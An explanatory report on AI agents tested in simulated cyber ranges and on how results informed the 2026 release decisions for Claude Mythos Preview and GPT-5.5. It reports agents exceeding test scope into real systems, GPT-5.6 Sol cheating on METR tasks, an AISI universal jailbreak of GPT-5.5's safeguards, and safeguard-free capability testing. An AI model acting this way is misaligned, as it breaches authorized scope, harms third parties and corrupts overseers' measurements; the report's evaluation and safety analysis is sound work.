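# How AI agents are tested against access controls in cyber ranges, and how the results affect release decisions

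## What a cyber range is and what it measures

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people can practise or measure attacks without touching real systems. Security staff have trained on such networks for years. More recently, government institutes and AI companies have begun putting AI agents in them to test whether the agents can get into systems they have no permission to enter. An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. AI companies use the results, along with other evidence, to decide whether to release a new model, whom to offer it to and what protections to put around it.

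### Access controls in a small company

An access control is any mechanism that restricts who may use a system or its data. In an invented company of forty people that designs batteries, every employee has a login that opens their own mail and some shared folders. Two IT staff also have an administrator account, which lets them create users, reset passwords and install software on any office machine. The battery designs are on a research network, separated from the office network by a barrier that admits traffic from only a few researchers' machines. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove their holder may enter these systems.

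An intruder who gets an ordinary employee's password has initial access, the first position inside the network. The intruder can read that employee's mail but can't yet reach the designs. To do that, the intruder must gain control of an account with more rights, then of a machine that the barrier lets through, and then get past whatever login protects the designs. Each position makes the next one possible, so testers describe an attack on a network as a chain of steps.

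Suppose an administrator has left a password in a shared folder. Anyone who reads the folder can log in as an administrator, even though the company has not given them permission. A system can allow access that its owner has not authorized, and in several incidents in 2026, agents used such access.

### From puzzles to networks

Before ranges, testers relied mostly on capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained security puzzles in which the agent has to find a short piece of text, the flag, hidden on a vulnerable machine. Scoring is easy because a program only has to compare the agent's answer with the flag. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), built its early cyber tests this way, commissioning some puzzles and adapting others from public competitions. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk from inside the institute's cyber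 testing work, Ghanem (2025) explains that the public puzzles were appealing because hundreds of people had already attempted them. Those attempts gave AISI a human baseline, but unfortunately the people who made them had also posted their solutions online.

Leaked answers were a smaller problem than what CTFs leave out. According to Ghanem, most CTFs run only on Linux servers and link at most a handful of machines, all of which can reach one another. They contain few false trails and rarely any realistic monitoring. At the battery company, a CTF might test whether an agent can get past one particular login, but not whether it can work out which account is worth having, find the few machines that the barrier lets through, and do all this without setting off an alarm. Puzzle designers leave out much of that work because it is tedious, though Ghanem thinks the tedious parts are probably the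 bottlenecks most worth measuring.

Ghanem concedes that each missing feature could be added to a puzzle. AISI preferred to build whole ranges from scratch, partly because the existing ones suited it badly. Most of those are designed to train people and tend to guide the trainee towards one lesson at a time. Programs that generate ranges automatically are poor at producing a coherent network, in which a document on one machine might describe the layout of another.

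The security company Irregular, which builds tests for AI models, makes a similar case. Its *CyScenarioBench* distinguishes single tasks, paths of several steps, and full campaigns with more than one possible route. Irregular says models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. It concludes that tests made up only of single tasks underestimate the risk. But the failure it describes seems to show that such tests overestimate the risk, because a model can score well on them without being able to combine its skills.

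### A test from start to finish

The tester first sets an objective. For the battery company, this might be copying a particular design file out of the research network. Ranges allow objectives that can't be reduced to finding a hidden flag, such as changing how a piece of simulated industrial equipment behaves.

AISI's ranges give the agent initial access because, according to Ghanem, attackers have many ways to obtain it. The results therefore don't cover getting in from outside, which in practice often means deceiving an employee. Irregular's scenarios include some of that work, with simulated employees who respond to attempts at manipulation with varying degrees of caution.

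A model on its own only produces text, so testers wrap it in software that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the output. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls this software scaffolding. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that scaffolding can significantly change performance even when the underlying model stays the same, so a range measures a model together with its scaffolding.

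Scope is the set of systems the tester has authorized the agent to attack or use, and the actions it may take. It might cover every machine in the battery company but exclude the public internet and the software that runs the simulation. A tester can write the scope into the agent's instructions, enforce it with technical barriers, or do both. On its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps, a security firm that built ranges for AISI, advertises scenarios with defined boundaries and known routes to completion, but no prescribed method. Without a known route, a tester could not tell whether the agent had failed or the task was impossible.

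The tester also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one run, or complete attempt. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on its ranges with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model's performance was still improving at that limit. An agent that fails within its budget might therefore have succeeded with a larger one, which a well-funded attacker could supply.

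An agent's performance varies from run to run, so testers repeat the run. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of ranges, compares three runs at each step limit and reports instability between them. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten runs, but even ten leave an agent's success rate uncertain. If an agent succeeds in three of ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate is about 7% to 65%, and ten straight failures are still compatible with a success rate of one in four. The rate per run also understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. At 30% per run, the chance of at least one success in ten independent runs is about 97%, provided that nobody notices the failed attempts and shuts the attacker out.

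Finally, the tester scores the runs, either by steps or by full completion, which can give quite different impressions. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in three of ten runs. The average shows how far the agent usually gets, and a record of the steps shows where it stalls, but only full completion shows that it reached the final objective. If the steps come in a fixed order, an agent that gets stuck at the fifth provides no evidence about its skill at the twentieth.

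How far these scores apply to real networks depends heavily on the defences. The ranges in AISI's April test had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the agent for actions that would have triggered security alerts. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems to which the attacker already has access. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers achieved 41–100% success on static networks, but 0–55% once the experimenters added AI defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests include active defenders.

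### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Cyber safeguards are the filters, refusals and monitoring meant to stop a deployed model from helping with attacks. They interfere with tests of ability, because if a model refuses to attack the battery company, the tester can't tell whether it could have succeeded. Testers therefore look for ways around the safeguards or ask the developer for a version without them. Developers frequently give US government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some outside testers get a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

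Such a test estimates what the model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards, or who had stolen the model and run it without them. It does not predict what an ordinary customer will get, since the public product may refuse the first request. Nor is the result a firm upper limit, because a determined user might build better scaffolding or spend more tokens, and customers may use a different version from the one tested. A few weeks after its April test, AISI tried a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview and got better results on both of its ranges.

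Charnock and colleagues warn, however, that a developer who reports only results with safeguards on may make a model look less dangerous than it will be once users discover a jailbreak, a way of getting around its refusals.

Results from tests run without safeguards affect release decisions largely through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger protections. A company sets these thresholds in advance in its safety policy. It may still release a model above a threshold if it judges those protections good enough, but it needs a separate test to judge that.

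### Ability, permission and misuse

Three questions about these tests are easy to confuse. One, about capability, is whether the agent can get in when told to. The natural way to answer it is in a range with the safeguards off, where the tester orders the agent to take the battery designs and counts how often it succeeds.

A cyber range can also test propensity, which here means whether the agent tends to exceed its permission when nobody has told it to. A tester might give the agent an ordinary office task at the battery company, such as compiling a sales report, and put one of the necessary files behind a login that the agent doesn't have. The tester also places a password where the agent can find it, as if an administrator had left it there by mistake. An agent that uses the password has exceeded its permission, even if the finished report is useful, while an agent that stops and explains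 the obstacle has stayed within it.

Capability tests sometimes produce evidence about propensity by accident, when an agent told to attack one set of systems moves on to others outside its scope. In August 2026 AISI disclosed unauthorized access to the code-sharing site GitHub during its evaluation of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that the two companies had disclosed days earlier that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

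Testers also check whether the deployed safeguards stop a person from misusing the model. The tester leaves the safeguards on, poses as a malicious customer and tries to get the model's help with an attack. AISI treats this as a separate area of work from measuring cyber capability.

A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to another. A model might be able to take the battery designs, always stay within its permissions during office work, and still help any thief who words the request cleverly. Another model might be mediocre at attacking systems but take every password it finds. However, capability can affect propensity results. A weak model may stay within its permissions only because it cannot exceed them, so a reassuring propensity result can become out of date as capability grows.

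### Who runs the tests, and on what terms

AI companies test their own models and have the fullest access to them. They also have an interest in the outcome, which is part of the case for outside testers. AISI has been building its evaluation team since November 2023. In *Early lessons*, it claimed independence as an advantage but said the science was too new for anyone to certify a model as safe.

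The US counterpart, a centre within NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By late October 2026 it had become CAISSI, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called "recently renamed". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on still-unreleased models. Its agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

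Contractors such as SpecterOps and Irregular supply many of the ranges. Irregular keeps its scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting the scenarios behind a score.

Outside testers usually work under terms that the developer has agreed to, often with little time. Charnock and colleagues report that testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In *Early lessons*, AISI estimated that a light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that its most thorough work takes several weeks. Testers can often query the model but not examine its internal workings, and confidentiality agreements may restrict what they can share.

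Access can also depend on politics. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, 2026). By 12 October the administration had reportedly reversed the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister said AISI would keep its access before release (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

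The American arrangements are voluntary. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* explains that an executive order of June 2026 provides for government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release, under nondisclosure terms. The administration settled the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore cannot check what a model has to do to pass.

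## The Last Ones and Cooling Tower: two weakly defended networks

In the first half of 2026, AISI reported scores from two of its own cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones imitates a company's office network. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment in a plant. No model had finished either attack in March, but one had finished both by May. However, neither network is well defended, and most of the scores are based on only ten runs.

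### The two networks

The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnets (sections of a network), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that the agent starts with initial access but no credentials. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps. Its charts also mark nine milestones, which The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes as running from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network.

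Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but the agent must get through ordinary IT systems before it can attack the operational technology, the machines that control industrial equipment. If an agent fails in the IT systems, the test doesn't show whether it could have attacked the operational technology.

AISI fills both networks with weaknesses that are common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials, according to its summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It also makes sure that the weaknesses connect to form an attack path. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists this intentional path among the ways in which The Last Ones differs from a real network. An intruder in a real company can't be sure that such a path exists.

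Both ranges lack active defenders and the defensive tools that many companies run. They record detections, but agents face no penalty for setting off alerts. In a real company, an intruder who triggers an alarm at step five may have lost access by step six, whereas in The Last Ones an agent can set off alarms throughout all 32 steps without being stopped. This probably makes the ranges much easier for agents, since *AgentCyberRange* found that current systems leave warning signals when they work against defences.

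### The March baseline

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which AISI published in March 2026, compared how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on both ranges with different token budgets. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8. Both had the same budget, so the extra steps reflect a better model rather than more computing effort.

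The best single run on The Last Ones reached 22 of the 32 steps. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past three.

Steps are a rough measure of progress because some take much longer than others. The researchers estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones, and that the 22 steps completed in the best run would take about six of those hours. The run therefore covered 69% of the steps but only 43% of the estimated human time. The remaining ten steps would take about eight hours, more than twice as long per step on average as the completed ones.

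A month later, AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview estimated that the attack, which still had 32 steps, would take a human expert 20 hours, up from its March estimate of 14. AISI's later reports repeat the higher figure without explaining the change. AISI might have added work to the range or revised its judgement of how fast an expert would be. The change doesn't affect the count of steps or completed runs, but it does affect any conversion of scores into hours of expert work.

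### What a larger token budget buys

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% in the March study. The operator needed only a higher limit and the money to pay for it, not special skill.

The researchers describe the relationship as log-linear and saw no plateau. Roughly,

average steps = a + b × log₂(tokens),

where a and b are constants for a given model. Each doubling of the budget then adds about the same number of steps, b, whatever the starting point. For Opus 4.6 one can estimate b from two published averages, 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and the 16 steps that AISI reported in April for budgets of up to 100 million. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling bought a little under two steps. If the pattern held, another six steps would take a billion tokens.

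AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, so a billion tokens would still cost only about $850 at the same price. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because the attack has only 32 steps and an agent may meet one it cannot solve at any budget.

A low token budget understates ability most on long attacks, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. At 10 million, even models that can finish the attack would therefore have scored zero completions, and a reader might have concluded that they lacked the skill.

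AISI and Irregular found the same problem with shorter tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow tasks, which each test a specific skill, only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and the most expensive less than $60. Low limits also make the gap between newer and older models look smaller than it would be for an attacker with a larger budget, because newer models generally make better use of extra tokens.

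AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an exploit runs. The same increases brought little improvement on a health benchmark. Extra tokens also don't help once an agent has made a fatal mistake, so Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On hard tasks, this figure falls at first as the token budget grows, because more runs succeed, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to runs that would fail anyway.

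### From no completions to seven in ten

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, which equalled the best single run in the March study. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps behind that average, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps each, still more than Opus 4.6's average of 16 over its ten runs. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the IT sections, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

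At the end of April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 also got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The same post lists three completions of The Last Ones for GPT-5.5 instead of two. The Decoder's description of the post's chart calls the model GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the extra completion may have come from a different version. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still gave GPT-5.5's result as two of ten.

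By then both companies had newer models. AISI tested early checkpoints of Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished The Last Ones in six and seven of ten runs, respectively. Mythos 5 failed Cooling Tower, reaching two milestones in the operational technology and none of the other five. This is odd because AISI judged the model similar to Mythos Preview overall, and AISI drew no strong conclusion from it.

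Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were still behind, but at least one could now finish The Last Ones. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in one of ten runs in July. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

The table gives the completions for The Last Ones with a 95% interval for each, calculated from the published counts.

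| Model and month of report | Completed runs | 95% interval for the success rate | Average steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, April | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 16 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | 22 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5, April | 2 of 10 | 6–51% | about 22 | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | – | AISI |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | – | AISI |
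| Claude Mythos 5, June | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | – | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7 of 10 | 40–89% | – | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3, July | 1 of 10 | 2–40% | 17 | UK AISI and CAISI |

AISI also tested the summer's models on Doing Life, a 23-step range that resembles The Last Ones but adds modest defences: antivirus software on every machine, older protocols switched off and cryptographic signatures on network traffic. Like The Last Ones, it has no active defenders. As of July, no model had finished it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in one. OpenAI nevertheless describes the two ranges as similar in difficulty overall, so it is hard to say how much of the failure is due to the defences and how much to one or two difficult steps near the end.

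### What ten runs can establish

Going from three completions to six looks like a doubling of the success rate, but ten runs are too few to show that. Suppose that a model has some fixed chance of finishing the range each time. The Wilson interval, a common method for small samples, collects all the values of that chance that fit reasonably well with the observed count. For an observed share p in n runs it is

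(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three completions in ten give 0.36 ± 0.25, or about 11% to 60%. (The 7% to 65% quoted earlier for the same count comes from a more cautious method.) Six in ten give about 31% to 83%. A success rate of 45%, say, lies comfortably inside both intervals.

Two checkpoints can really differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare the counts directly. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints completed nine of twenty runs between them, three by the older and six by the newer. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but these counts don't establish it.

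The Cooling Tower results give some further support, since the newer checkpoint finished the range three times and the older one never did. AISI's April report does not give the number of runs for the older checkpoint. Even if it had ten, a split of three to none, in either direction, would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. Mythos 5 later failed on the same range, which is another reason to give three successes little weight.

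Ten runs are enough to show larger differences. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, while the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it six times. If the two models were equally capable, chance would produce a split this large only about 1% of the time. The counts are therefore good evidence that the best models improved between February and May, though they are of little use for comparing two versions of one model a few weeks apart.

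They can't show that two models are equal, either. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5's parity with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On The Last Ones, two completions against three would be unsurprising whether the models were equally reliable or one was twice as reliable as the other.

A tester would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. At Opus 4.6 prices, the 84 runs would cost about $7,000. Mythos Preview could cost five times as much per token, which would raise the total to about $36,000. That seems affordable for an evaluation that may influence the release of a major model, though testers may have only a week or two with the model.

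A thousand attempts at The Last Ones would measure a model's success rate on that range very precisely, but would give little evidence about how it would do against a company with a different network layout and different mistakes. AISI needs more ranges to reduce that uncertainty.

The average number of steps is more informative than the number of completions, because it gives a run that stops at step 30 more credit than one that stops at step 3. The best models' average rose from 16 steps (Opus 4.6) to 22 (Mythos Preview in April) and then to the 28.5 that UK AISI and CAISI reported in July. Those gains came in the later steps of the attack, which take a person longer according to the March estimate. Both the averages and the completion counts therefore show that models improved a good deal. The averages also have a margin of error, but outsiders can't calculate it properly because AISI's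 charts show the range between the worst and best runs instead of every score.

### How fast manageable tasks are getting longer

AISI's other evidence of progress comes from its narrow cyber tasks. For each model, it estimates a time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability and 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models over time to estimate how long the horizon takes to double.

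In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the revised rate the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8 times at the earlier rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

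These estimates combine results from dozens of tasks and several models, so they avoid the main weakness of the range scores. Removing any one model from the February fit still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research nonprofit that measures horizons on software tasks. Both sets of results suggest rapid progress, but neither shows whether one checkpoint of Mythos Preview was better than another at crossing a network.

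Horizons also have weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token limit. The suite can therefore show that the newest models have long horizons, but it can't measure how long they are. If AISI lifted the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon.

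The token limit also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to 14. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours in May, so the 14-hour figure appears to be partly an extrapolation.

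METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated on METR's software tasks. When METR (2026) counted cheating as failure, it estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours at 50% reliability, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR thinks its tasks can measure.

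## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5: two release decisions

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each presented a model that could sometimes complete The Last Ones. The two models scored about the same in AISI's tests, both on that range and on its expert-level narrow tasks, where GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Yet Anthropic gave its model only to selected organisations, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 into ChatGPT sixteen days later. The difference came from the other evidence each company relied on and the measures each trusted to keep attackers out, not from the range scores.

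### Mythos Preview: a restriction outside the safety policy

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven other organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity work, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

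Anthropic based its release decision mainly on the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in real software. It reported that within weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-days, flaws that the software's developers did not know about. By then, capture-the-flag puzzles were no longer informative. According to the model's system card, Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles in one set in each of ten trials, so a stronger model could not have scored higher.

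In one of the newer tests, Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of known crashes from an older version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working exploits. It did so far more reliably than Claude Opus 4.6, but almost every success relied on the same two bugs. Anthropic had also left out the browser's sandbox, which limits what a compromised web page can reach. The test is therefore good evidence that the model can exploit flaws someone has already found, but much weaker evidence that it could break into an up-to-date browser.

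Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. In its assessment under the policy, which covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, the company concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It assessed cyber ability separately and applied no capability threshold to it. Without a threshold, Anthropic was free to decide for itself whether to restrict the model, and outsiders can't point to a level of cyber ability at which it would have to restrict the next one.

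Because so few users had access, Anthropic kept its other cyber safeguards light. Automated classifiers monitored for uses that are almost never legitimate, such as writing computer worms, and for riskier kinds of security work, such as developing exploits. They didn't block any of these uses, because blocking would have hindered the defenders the programme was meant to help. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block the uses that are almost never legitimate and, in many or most cases, high-risk work such as exploit development. It intended to test new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk.

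### GPT-5.5: a public release below the highest threshold

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. It launched on paid plans for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, with API access to follow, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has cyber thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) rates GPT-5.5 High, the same level as GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). The next level, Critical, covers novel attacks on well-defended targets without human help.

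GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's own set of cyber ranges, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. A model needed only one success in 16 runs to pass a scenario, so the score is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds one time in ten would pass a scenario about 81% of the time. GPT-5.5 also solved seven of the company Irregular's eleven long scenarios, but its average success rate was only 26%, still a large improvement on GPT-5.4's 9%. CAISI also tested the model before release, and its experts found only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex when they probed GPT-5.5 by hand.

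To rule out the Critical capability level, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, with a large computing budget. The model worked for days and found credible flaws, some of which it could partly exploit, but it never produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI attributed this to the model's poor judgement about which leads deserved more effort.

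These results are more relevant to the two decisions than AISI's range results. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had often developed working exploits for flaws it had discovered itself. If both companies' accounts are right, Mythos Preview may have been considerably more dangerous than GPT-5.5 at this skill, which The Last Ones hardly tests because AISI builds that range around common weaknesses. The comparison is weak, however, because each company chose its own targets and definition of success. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could not discover a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

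OpenAI relied on several layers of protection for the public release. It trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity, and another model checks the answers in those conversations and blocks any that are too risky. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

Vetted defenders can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which relaxes these blocks. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, describes how it works. Approved users get help with tasks such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works, but OpenAI still blocks requests to steal credentials or attack other people's systems. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorized attacks on test systems. OpenAI trained that version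 mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

### When AISI's results arrived

Anthropic had cyber range results before it announced its decision. Its system card describes tests by unnamed external testers, in which an early version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network but failed to complete one on an industrial network. The card's caveats about these tests match, almost word for word, those that OpenAI's system card attributes to AISI, so the tester was very probably AISI. AISI published its own report the week after the announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

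The published report therefore can't have influenced the decision, though the private results could have. Anthropic considered outside testing in its overall risk assessment, but it attributes the restriction to its own test results, especially the zero-days. There is no public evidence that the range result affected the decision.

AISI tested GPT-5.5 before release, and OpenAI included the findings in its system card. The card reports one completion of The Last Ones in ten runs and AISI's later publication reports two, a difference too small to matter. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 High although neither could finish the range, so finishing it did not move GPT-5.5 to a higher level. The range is a weakly defended network, so completing it could not have shown that the model was Critical. OpenAI did change the model's safeguards in response to AISI's test of them.

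### Safeguard testing as evidence

Before a company offers a model rated High to the public, it needs evidence that the model's safeguards are hard to bypass. OpenAI sends this evidence to its internal Safety Advisory Group, which judged that the safeguards for GPT-5.5 sufficiently reduced the risks.

AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests. It got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited content for every malicious query that OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop. A professional criminal group could easily spend that much time, then reuse the jailbreak or sell it. An ordinary customer might take longer to find one than the invited testers did, because the attempts might set off OpenAI's monitoring and lose the customer the account.

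OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify the final set-up because of a configuration problem in the version it received, and OpenAI released the model without that confirmation. OpenAI had separately commissioned outside experts to attack the safeguards, and the final version blocked every serious jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from those campaigns.

Blocking known methods is easier than resisting new ones. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a way through the safeguards, and OpenAI published no comparable figure for the final version. A new attempt on a correctly configured copy could have provided one, probably with a short delay. The final safeguards may have been much stronger than the ones AISI broke, but neither AISI nor the public could tell.

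On difficult cases drawn from real use, GPT-5.5 itself followed OpenAI's cyber policy 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4, so the outer layers of safeguards also had more violations to catch.

A jailbreak test would have been less informative about Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, because the model's classifiers blocked nothing. Anthropic protected the release mainly by limiting who could log in.

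### Outsiders reach Mythos Preview

That protection reportedly failed on the first day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that a few people in a private online chat had been using the model since its announcement. They got in partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment.

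David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but this was a guess based only on how easily the chat group had got in.

The lack of blocking made a leak more serious. Anthropic had relaxed its safeguards because it trusted the users, but the relaxed safeguards also applied to anyone who got in another way. Still, the reported breach involved a few people, and Anthropic or its vendor could cut off their access. A universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, by contrast, could in principle spread to any subscriber until OpenAI found and blocked it.

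### How much time a restriction buys

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. How long it lasts depends partly on when a comparable open-weight model appears, because the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor private copies or take them back. AISI calls this interval preparation time. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on cyber ranges. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

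If the lag stayed the same, open-weight models would reach Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026. AISI cautions against this kind of projection because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps, which open-weight developers may not repeat with the same lag. It also considers the range comparison weaker evidence than the narrow tasks.

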